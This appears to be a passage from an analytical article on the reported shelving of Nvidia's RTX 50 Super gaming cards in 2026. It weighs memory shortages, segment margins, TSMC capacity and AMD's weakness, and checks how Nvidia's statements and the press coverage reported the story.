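Nvidia's managers reportedly said the AI business needed priority for memory. To show why Nvidia would choose this, Ma and Liu gave figures that TrendForce summarised. Gaming GPUs brought in about 8% of Nvidia's revenue in the nine months to October 2025, down from roughly 35% in the same period of 2022. Operating margin, the share of sales left after the costs of making, developing and selling products but before interest and tax, was about 65% in the segment that includes AI chips and about 40% in the graphics segment.

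### Checking the figures

The 2025 figures match Nvidia's *Form 10-Q*, the quarterly report it filed with the US securities regulator for the period ending 26 October 2025. Gaming revenue was $12.3 billion out of $147.8 billion, or 8.3%. The 2022 figure is also right, since Nvidia's results for the first three quarters of that financial year add up to about $7.2 billion of gaming revenue out of $20.9 billion, just under 35%.

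Gaming's share fell because the rest of the company grew much faster. Gaming revenue rose by about 70% between the two periods, while data centre revenue rose from $11.4 billion to $131.4 billion. The 70% slightly overstates gaming's growth, because gaming sales collapsed during 2022 as the pandemic boom and demand from cryptocurrency miners ended.

The table shows the margins for the same nine months and for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, from NVIDIA's later filing.

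| Period | Segment | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months to October 2025 | Compute & Networking | $131.8 billion | $86.1 billion | 65.3% |
| Nine months to October 2025 | Graphics | $16.0 billion | $6.4 billion | 40.2% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | Compute & Networking | $88.3 billion | $62.7 billion | 71.0% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | Graphics | $7.9 billion | $3.9 billion | 49.2% |

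In 2025 Nvidia's Compute & Networking segment covered AI accelerators, the networking equipment that links them, most of the company's car business and its robotics computers. The Graphics segment covered GeForce gaming cards, but also workstation cards for engineers and designers, a game streaming service, some software and car entertainment systems. Gaming revenue equaled 77% of the Graphics segment's revenue. Workstation cards sell for far more than gaming cards with similar chips, so the margin on gaming cards alone was probably below 40%.

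The 65% margin is lower than normal for the AI business because it includes a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips, which were made for China and which Nvidia could no longer export without a licence. Without the charge, the margin would have been nearly 69%. Both segments' margins also depend partly on accounting choices, because Nvidia divides shared engineering costs between them and leaves out staff share awards. A gap of 25 points or more is too large to come from those choices alone.

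Nvidia's graphics business made $6.4 billion of profit in nine months, and having a bigger AI business is not in itself a reason to hold back a gaming card. Nvidia has a reason only if both businesses need the same scarce supply, in this case memory. The useful comparison is then profit per gigabyte of memory, which margins don't show because they measure profit against sales.

### Gaming disappears from the accounts

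Nvidia no longer reports gaming revenue separately. The last quarter with its own gaming figure ended on 25 January 2026, according to Our World in Data (2026). Since then Nvidia has divided its sales into Data Center and Edge Computing. It defines Edge Computing as devices for AI outside data centres, "including PCs, game consoles, workstations, AI-RAN base stations, robotics and automotive". AI-RAN base stations are mobile phone masts that also run AI software.

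An analyst asked about the change on NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 20 May. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, replied that "we wanted you to understand our business better" and talked about how varied AI customers had become. That may well be the reason, but investors can no longer see whether GeForce sales are rising or falling, in the same year that Nvidia reportedly gave AI chips priority over gaming.

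NVIDIA announced in November that its revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from Data Center. That leaves about $8.2 billion, or 7% of the total, for Edge Computing. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the filing, gives the same Edge Computing revenue, up 42% from a year earlier.

Our World in Data found that Nvidia's Edge Computing category equals the sum of the old categories outside the data centre, so gaming cannot have been more than 7% of revenue. A year earlier, gaming made up 74% of that sum. At the same share, gaming would have earned about $6 billion in the October quarter, or 5% of revenue. If gaming revenue had instead stayed at the previous year's $4.3 billion, it would have been under 4% of revenue.

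The lower end looks more likely, because Nvidia has credited workstations for most of the growth. On the May call, finance chief Colette Kress said that demand for Blackwell workstations was robust and that consumer demand had fallen modestly because of higher memory and system prices. Nvidia gave much the same account of the July quarter. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, calculated that total revenue had risen by nearly $19.6 billion from the previous quarter. That increase is more than four times Nvidia's gaming revenue for the October 2025 quarter.

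The results of the Graphics segment, which Nvidia was still reporting in July, suggest the same thing. Its revenue was 46% higher than a year earlier, and its margin rose from about 42% in the April quarter to 49% in the July quarter. A shift from gaming cards to workstation cards would have this effect, although higher prices for gaming cards could have contributed. Graphics revenue was also $0.7 billion larger than all of Edge Computing, so Nvidia must be counting some graphics products as data centre sales, most likely server versions of its workstation cards.

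### How the two businesses compete for memory

Nvidia's gaming cards use GDDR7 memory and its largest AI chips use HBM, so Nvidia cannot move memory from one to the other. The two compete for production capacity at memory factories. Gaming cards also compete for GDDR7 with the Nvidia professional and AI products that use it.

Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3e needed about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits with the same generation of manufacturing process, and that it expected a higher ratio for HBM4. HBM's vertical connections and very wide data interface take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one bad layer or connection can ruin a whole stack. For example, if each of twelve layers had a 99% chance of being added correctly, only about 89% of the stacks would work.

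A Blackwell Ultra accelerator carries 288 gigabytes of HBM3e. At Micron's ratio, this uses about as much wafer area as 864 gigabytes of DDR5, which is the amount of memory on 54 RTX 5080s. The same area would supply fewer than 54 cards in practice, because their GDDR7, like HBM3e, holds fewer bits per square millimetre than DDR5. Even so, a few hundred thousand accelerators could crowd out a lot of ordinary memory.

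Memory makers decide what to produce based on what a wafer will earn. In mid-2025, HBM3e cost over four times as much per gigabyte as DDR5 but took three times the wafer area, so a wafer of HBM3e brought in at least a third more revenue. The price gap has since narrowed so much that DDR5 now earns more per wafer. At DDR5's October 2026 price and TrendForce's 2027 forecast for HBM4, a wafer of DDR5 would earn about two to three times as much as a wafer of HBM4, even if HBM4 took only three times the wafer area per gigabyte.

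HBM therefore explains the pressure on gaming memory in 2025 better than it does in late 2026. By then, memory makers were maintaining HBM output mainly to fulfil contracts and serve important customers, and the main rival to GDDR7 was server DRAM, much of which also goes into AI data centres.

Nvidia has more direct control over GDDR7, which its RTX PRO cards also use. In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, an AI chip for handling very long inputs, and planned to give each one 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, enough for five RTX 5080 Supers. So when managers reportedly spoke in December of giving AI priority for memory, Nvidia had other products of its own that could use the chips meant for the Super cards.

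Nvidia could have outbid most other buyers of GDDR7 if it had wanted the chips for gamers badly enough. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, and to $390 billion by October according to secwatch.observer. These sums cover far more than memory, but their scale suggests that Nvidia was not short of money.

### What a gigabyte earns

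Dividing each card's price by its memory gives a rough comparison of the uses of GDDR7. The table uses launch prices for gaming cards and the prices rumoured in November 2025 for the Super cards. For the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, it uses about $8,500, the price at which American retailers listed it in spring 2025.

| Card | GDDR7 | Price | Sales value per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $299 | $37 |
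| RTX 5060 Ti, larger version | 16 GB | $429 | $27 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $749 | $47 |
| RTX 5070 Ti Super | 24 GB | $749–799 (rumoured) | $31–33 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $62 |
| RTX 5080 Super | 24 GB | $999–1,199 (rumoured) | $42–50 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $62 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 96 GB | about $8,500 | $89 |

The workstation card earns about 40% more per gigabyte of memory than the best gaming cards and almost three times as much as an RTX 5070 Ti Super would have. The Super cards compare poorly on this measure because they were meant to give gamers more memory for little extra money. That offer was attractive when memory was cheap, but a shortage makes it one of the worst uses of the available supply.

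Nvidia can put 32 memory chips of 3 gigabytes each in one RTX PRO 6000, which sells for about $8,500, or in four RTX 5080 Supers, which would have sold for $4,000–4,800 in total. The four gaming cards would also have needed about twice as much silicon from TSMC, because each uses a GB203, which is about half the size of the workstation card's GB202.

The comparison is limited because it uses the prices of finished cards, and Nvidia receives only part of that money. Board partners and shops take a share, and some of a workstation card's price pays for technical support and testing with professional software. The launch prices are also out of date. PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs* reported that the RTX 5090 was selling for over $4,000 in mid-2026. That is over $125 a gigabyte, more than the workstation card's 2025 price per gigabyte, but workstation prices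 may have risen too, and it is unclear how much of the increase reached Nvidia.

Nvidia gains from moving memory to the RTX PRO 6000 only if customers buy the extra cards. TrendForce said in July 2026 that the card had not brought the GDDR7 orders the industry expected, while Nvidia described workstation sales as strong. Both can be true if sales grew quickly from a small base. In that case, workstation cards may not have needed all the 3-gigabyte chips that the Super series would have used, so demand for them may not fully explain the reported decision to shelve the series.

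The comparison is even rougher for HBM. Huang told CNBC in March 2024 that a Blackwell AI chip would cost $30,000–40,000. The first version had 192 gigabytes of HBM, so the price was $156–208 a gigabyte, about two and a half to three times the figure for an RTX 5090. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, and dividing by three gives $52–69, close to the gaming card's $62. On these numbers, Nvidia's sales from a given area of memory wafer are similar in both businesses, but it keeps more of each dollar as profit in AI. The estimate is only a guide, since Nvidia mostly sells complete systems and GDDR7 takes more area than DDR5.

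Memory costs affect AI products too. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the quarter ending January 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, that drop equals $3.6–4.9 billion, around half of Edge Computing's sales in the October quarter. Nvidia gave no cause in its outlook. Blackwood listed memory costs and the complexity of the new systems among the questions facing investors, and both probably contributed.

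### Weak competition from AMD

Mujtaba's industry sources named weak competition as one reason for the delay, and he noted that AMD had also moved its next generation of gaming GPUs to 2027. He was not persuaded that weak competition mattered. He thought Nvidia competed mainly with its own older cards and had a reason to release the Super series anyway, because gamers had been complaining about how little memory its cards had.

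The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation, because AMD was already weak when Nvidia was developing the refresh. Jon Peddie Research put Nvidia's share of desktop graphics cards at 94% in the second quarter of 2025, when the first Super specifications leaked, and at about 89% in the third quarter of 2026. If a lack of competition were enough to stop the Super cards, Nvidia probably would not have designed them. Nvidia had little to lose by waiting while AMD was weak, but something else must have changed in late 2025.

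### Limited capacity at TSMC

Mujtaba's sources also said that AI GPUs were getting priority on production lines. This is plausible because the RTX 50 cards and the Blackwell AI chips use closely related versions of the same TSMC process, so they compete for factory capacity. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call lists chip manufacturing, memory, power and financing as constraints on the AI boom.

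Limited capacity at TSMC could explain a cut to gaming cards in general, but it doesn't explain well why Nvidia would hold back the Super cards in particular. An RTX 5080 Super would use the same GPU as an RTX 5080, so Nvidia could replace one with the other without ordering more wafers from TSMC.

The shortages in January 2026 also fit a shortage of memory better than a shortage of GPUs. Only the 16-gigabyte version of the RTX 5060 Ti ran short, though both versions use the same GPU. If GPUs had been in short supply, both versions should have become scarce, and Nvidia might even have preferred to make the 16-gigabyte version, which brings in $50 more per GPU.

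### A Super card too expensive to sell

The last explanation is that Nvidia could have obtained the memory but could not have sold the cards at a price that covered its cost. The rumoured prices left at most $25 for each extra gigabyte on an RTX 5080 Super and about $6 on an RTX 5070 Ti Super, far less than the memory reportedly cost by July 2026.

This fits the July leak's claim that chip prices caused the hold. It fits December 2025 less well, because memory prices had only begun their steepest rise. But Nvidia's managers could have foreseen the increase, since they negotiate with memory makers months ahead. They might also have worried that a price set in January would become unprofitable by summer, and raising a new card's official price soon after launch is embarrassing.

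The cost of memory and the priority given to AI help explain the same decision. The more professional customers will pay for a product with 3-gigabyte chips, the more memory makers can charge for those chips, and the harder it becomes to sell them to gamers. This can happen without Nvidia deliberately taking memory away from its gaming business, although demand for its own professional cards helps push the price too high for its gaming cards.

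### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different expectations about when the Super cards would return and which other products would be scarce.

| Main obstacle | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too few 3 GB chips | Workstation cards are also hard to get, and the Super cards arrive once supply improves, even at high prices |
| Chips too expensive for gamers | Workstation cards stay in stock, and the Super cards arrive when the chips get cheaper |
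| Nvidia prefers professional and AI products | Those products absorb new GDDR7 supply while gaming cards stay short of memory |
| Weak competition from AMD | Nvidia launches a refresh soon after AMD releases a strong card, even if memory is still expensive |
| Limited capacity at TSMC | Cards with 8 GB are as scarce as cards with 16 GB, and supply improves as AI chips move to a newer process |

The TSMC explanation can be tested in 2027. Nvidia began shipping its Rubin AI systems in the quarter to October 2026, and Rubin uses a newer TSMC process than the RTX 50 cards. As Rubin replaces Blackwell in data centres, TSMC should have more capacity for gaming chips. If 16-gigabyte cards remain expensive after that, GPU manufacturing was probably not the bottleneck.

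The evidence so far suggests that memory was the main obstacle and that AMD's weakness made the delay less damaging to Nvidia. It is less clear whether Nvidia couldn't get enough 3-gigabyte chips, found them too expensive, or preferred to use them in other products. Answering that would require knowing how many of those chips Nvidia bought in 2026 and which products they went into, but both of its revenue breakdowns now combine gaming and workstation cards.

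## How Nvidia and the press responded

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. "Demand for GeForce RTX GPUs is strong, and memory supply is constrained," a spokesperson said, according to text that Awesome Capital copied from ZeroHedge. The spokesperson added that all GeForce products were in stock and shipping to customers, but didn't mention the Super cards, the RTX 60 series or the message that managers reportedly gave employees and suppliers in December.

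Outlets disagree about who received this reply. ZeroHedge wrote that Nvidia gave it to "the tech outlet", which seems to mean The Information. Fintool, a site for investors, wrote that it went to Tom's Hardware, and the games site FRVR quoted part of it from PC Mag. Nvidia probably sent the same statement to every outlet that asked.

### An answer Nvidia had used before

Nvidia had given nearly the same answer on 15 January 2026, three weeks before the article, when journalists asked about Hardware Unboxed's claim that the RTX 5070 Ti was at the end of its life. Nvidia replied that it was "continuing to ship all GeForce SKUs" (individual product models), according to AllMind AI's *Nvidia says all RTX 50-series GPUs will 'continue to ship'*, a machine-written summary of a news story.

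Nvidia's statement that it was shipping every GeForce model answered the January question of whether it had discontinued a card. It did not settle whether Nvidia had shelved the RTX 50 Super series, as reported in February, because Nvidia had never listed those cards and the statement would be true either way.

Nvidia didn't deny the report, but that doesn't confirm it. The company rarely discusses products it hasn't announced, and it might well have sent the same statement if the report had been wrong. Its reuse of the statement also suggests that the press office picked an approved text on memory and GeForce cards without weighing each of the article's claims. Nvidia's response shows only that it was willing to say publicly, twice in three weeks, that memory was limiting its gaming business. That supports the reason The Information gave for the decision, but doesn't show that Nvidia made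 that decision.

The words "in stock" are ZeroHedge's paraphrase and claim more than the January statement did. Nvidia ships mainly to board partners and distributors, so it can be shipping every model while shops have none. In The Verge, Bonifield overstated the shortage by describing the RTX 50 cards as consistently sold out at retailers. American shops were selling most of the 8-gigabyte cards at or below their launch prices in mid-January.

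### What Colette Kress told investors

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, reported gaming revenue of $3.7 billion on 25 February, according to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That figure covered a quarter that had ended eleven days before The Information's article. It was 47% higher than a year earlier, which she attributed to strong demand and "improved supply", but lower than the previous quarter's $4.3 billion. Kress said that demand was still strong and that distributors and shops had healthy stocks, but she expected supply constraints to hold gaming back "in Q1 and beyond", meaning from February 2026 onwards.

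Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein Research, then asked whether gaming revenue could still grow in the financial year ending January 2027, given the problems with memory. Kress replied that Nvidia would love to have more supply, but that it was "going to be very tight" for a couple of quarters. She said growth was possible if things improved by the end of the year, but it was too early to know.

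This was Nvidia's clearest public comment on gaming supply, but it was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Kress never said what was scarce. She probably meant memory, since the press office had already named it and she didn't correct Rasgon when he brought it up. She could also have meant factory capacity at TSMC, and 3DTested left both possibilities open.

Other outlets reported her words less accurately. FRVR wrote of "very tight" memory constraints, combining Kress's phrase "very tight" with Rasgon's subject, memory. Its headline said Nvidia "admits" the shortages will continue and gave 2028 as the date for new GPUs, although Kress had said nothing about future cards. Tom's Hardware attributed the remark to Jensen Huang, who was also on the call, but the transcript shows that Kress made it.

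TechSpot took Kress's warning about supply as "essentially confirming" that the RTX 50 Super cards would not appear soon, "or likely ever". That does not follow from what she said, because Nvidia could have released an expensive Super card in small numbers during a shortage. Tight supply made a launch less likely, but Kress did not indicate whether Nvidia planned one.

Kress probably meant that supply was "very tight" compared with what Nvidia could have sold, not that Nvidia was shipping few cards. That is different from The Information's claim that Nvidia was "slashing production". Jon Peddie Research estimates that the industry shipped more desktop graphics cards in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year.

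On the 20 May call, she shifted from supply to demand, saying that higher prices had slightly reduced what consumers bought. Her remark is not evidence of a production cut, and it offers another explanation for weak sales. According to NVIDIA's transcript, her only comment on supply in the prepared remarks was that the company as a whole was "not immune to supply challenges".

According to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), nobody mentioned gaming or GeForce on the 26 August call. Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that the price of memory had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further the following year. She said the scarcity was driven "in large part by the AI buildout itself", much the same as Ma and Liu had written in the first sentence of their article. She did not say that Nvidia had given its own AI products priority over gaming cards.

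Kress also attributed the forecast fall in gross margin to 71–72%, which Nvidia had not explained in its November outlook, to component prices, especially memory. She expected margins to recover to only 72–73% in the next financial year, even after price increases that Nvidia had already arranged. If memory prices are reducing margins on AI systems that cost millions of dollars, it is plausible that they made a $749 graphics card uneconomic.

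The August forecasts also made a brief shortage seem less likely. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of January 2028. She was talking mainly about data centres, so this doesn't directly extend her February estimate of "a couple quarters" for gaming. But gaming cards depend on some of the same factories, so their supply is unlikely to improve much while the AI bottleneck lasts.

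James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Huang on that call to rank the worst constraints, giving memory, chip manufacturing and data centre space as examples. Huang declined, saying "Our entire supply chain is challenged," and did not say whether memory or TSMC's capacity mattered more.

Huang had resigned by the November results, and the board had made Kress, who remained finance chief, interim chief executive while it looked for a successor. *Nvidia's October quarter earnings hit $115.8B, up 103%* (Takahashi, 2026), published on the games business site GamesBeat, quotes a statement about the Rubin AI systems, Nvidia's ambition and a roadmap that Kress called "on track". She didn't specify which products she meant, so the remark is weak evidence about an RTX 60 card. AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the November call, does not include gaming among the main subjects, which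 it lists as the results, AI demand, supply commitments, payments to shareholders, growth in the next financial year and the change of leadership.

The table sets the article's claims beside Nvidia's public statements.

| Claim in the article | What Nvidia has said publicly |
|---|---|
| The AI boom has made memory scarce | Kress said so in August |
| The shortage affects gaming cards | The press office said so in January and February, and Kress's February answer fits |
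| Nvidia is cutting RTX 50 production | Supply would be "very tight", but all models were still shipping |
| Nvidia gives its AI business priority for memory | Nothing direct |
| Managers announced a delay to Kicker in December 2025 | Nothing |
| Nvidia will release no new gaming chip in 2026 | Nothing beyond a notice that CES in January would bring no new GPUs |
| The RTX 60 series will come later than planned | Nothing |

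Nvidia has therefore supported the background to the report but has not addressed the claim that it shelved the RTX 50 Super. When Rasgon asked about growth, Kress could easily have mentioned an upcoming product that might help gaming revenue, but she talked only about supply. Her answer fits the report, but it is only weak support because finance chiefs seldom reveal products early.

### How the story changed from outlet to outlet

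Outlets differed most on whether Nvidia had delayed the Super cards or abandoned them. Bonifield's headline in The Verge used "delayed", which matches the published passages of The Information's article. heise online used "scrapped", which was defensible because it applied to 2026, but a reader who missed the year would think Nvidia had ended the project.

Fintool's heading for the Super cards reads "Canceled", but the text underneath describes an indefinite delay. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 Super And RTX 60 Launch Timing* distinguished between the two, describing a 2026 launch as unlikely and outright cancellation as something "some" people had suggested. The difference mattered to anyone with an old card, because a delay might be a reason to wait a few months, while a cancellation meant buying an existing RTX 50 card or waiting for the next generation.

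Outlets also varied in how certain they sounded. TrendForce wrote that Nvidia "may delay" its next gaming GPU and added "if true" to the claim about three decades. Newsquawk told traders that Nvidia "won't release" a new chip, citing The Information. Newsquawk was closer to the original, since The Information used the same words and attributed them to two people. TrendForce's caution was reasonable for a firm that couldn't question those two sources, but it made the sources sound less sure than they apparently were.

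#### The wrong memory and the wrong margin

The most misleading error was ZeroHedge's claim that a shortage of HBM, rather than GDDR7, caused the delay. A short summary of ZeroHedge's *Nvidia Could Delay New GPU Due To Deepening Memory Crunch* also wrongly says that the cost of HBM threatens the profits of Nintendo, whose consoles contain no HBM.

Confusing HBM with GDDR7, the memory gaming cards use, leads to the wrong forecast. Making more HBM can leave less factory space for GDDR7, so new HBM production lines could reduce the supply of gaming cards rather than increase it.

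GameRevolution's headline, *Nvidia Will Delay RTX 50 'Super' Cards Amid Storage Issues*, mistakenly refers to storage, which normally means flash memory. The article correctly refers to RAM, but it treats the shortage as the full explanation, whereas HotHardware kept the phrase "one reason".

Some retellings treated the article's operating margins as profit margins on individual products, as if Nvidia kept 65% of the price of an AI chip and 40% of the price of a gaming card. Both figures cover whole business segments and account for engineering costs. If the design of the Super cards was finished, Nvidia had already paid most of their engineering costs, so the figures don't show what it would earn by building another card.

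#### Dates and numbers from elsewhere

Bonifield, GameRevolution and Fintool all wrote that Nvidia's managers decided in December not to release the cards on schedule. But in the passages that other sites copied, December is when managers told employees and suppliers, so they could have decided weeks earlier. A December decision would make the leakers who described a delay in the autumn of 2025 look wrong or lucky, while an earlier one would make them look well informed.

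Coverage similarly changed the claims about the RTX 60 series. Tech4Gamers wrote in *Nvidia RTX 60 Series Delayed Beyond 2027 As Memory Shortages Intensify* that Nvidia appeared to have cancelled plans to ship the series in late 2027. The article's source had described the start of mass production at the end of that year, not the start of sales. Outlook Respawn's *NVIDIA Delays New Gaming GPU Launch Amid Memory Chip Shortage* (2026) opened by reporting that Nvidia had postponed the next generation, although the best-supported part of the story, which had two sources, was about an update to the current one.

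Fintool also reported that Nvidia had cut RTX 50 production by 20%. The number resembles MEGAsizeGPU's January figure of 15–20%, and nothing similar appears in the published passages of The Information's article. Because Fintool listed it with The Information's claims, a reader would naturally assume that it came from the article's two anonymous sources.

Outlook Respawn added that Micron's exit from the consumer memory market had worsened the strain. Micron had announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory and drives to consumers under its Crucial brand. That made building a PC harder, but graphics card makers never depended on Crucial for GDDR7, because it sold finished memory modules and drives.

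#### Many articles and one report

The FPS Review was wrong to write "corroborated by multiple secondary sources", because those outlets had no evidence of their own for the central claims. Outlook Respawn cited The Information through Sherwood News, a financial news site.

Repetition can make a story look better supported as it becomes less accurate. Fintool ("cancelled"), GameRevolution ("storage") and ZeroHedge ("HBM") were all describing the same article, and the extra details came from older leaks, general knowledge of the industry or mistakes. A reader who saw all three versions might have thought that three reporters had uncovered different parts of the story.

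### How investors and players reacted

Newsquawk marked its alert of 5 February as important for share traders, but Nvidia's investors had little reason to care about one gaming refresh. Gaming brought in about $16 billion of Nvidia's $215 billion revenue in the financial year that had just ended. If the Super cards would have raised gaming sales by a tenth, for example, the delay would cost Nvidia $1.6 billion in revenue over a year, or about 0.7% of its total. The loss might be smaller, since some buyers would choose an existing card and Nvidia could sell the memory in other products. A change in the share price that day would therefore be weak evidence about the report.

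Investors did worry about memory later that month, but Morningstar's *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat* linked their concern to rising memory prices, which matter to Nvidia because its chips need a lot of memory. An analyst at TD Cowen was reassured by Nvidia's confidence in a 75% gross margin. Kress's August forecast showed that the worry was justified.

The questions on the earnings calls are another sign that gaming mattered little to the market. In February, Rasgon asked about gaming in the second half of a question that began with data centres. In August, none of the eight analysts who spoke, including Rasgon, asked about it. When Nvidia's market value fell from $5.5 trillion to $3.72 trillion in the month before the November results, Takahashi attributed the fall to a wider sell-off in AI shares and Huang's resignation.

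Gaming journalists were openly disappointed. PC Gamer wrote after the February results that gamers were perhaps feeling like "the second string" behind Nvidia's AI business. HotHardware called it a difficult time to be a PC or console gamer, and expected delays to the next PlayStation and Xbox as well. The complaints came at the end of a record year for Nvidia, in which its gaming revenue grew by 41% but was small beside its $194 billion of data centre sales.

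The coverage reflects the feelings of hardware journalists more than those of players in general, whose behaviour is better judged from sales. Jon Peddie Research thinks buyers rushed to beat price rises in the second quarter. Those buyers evidently preferred the cards already in shops to waiting for a refresh with no release date.
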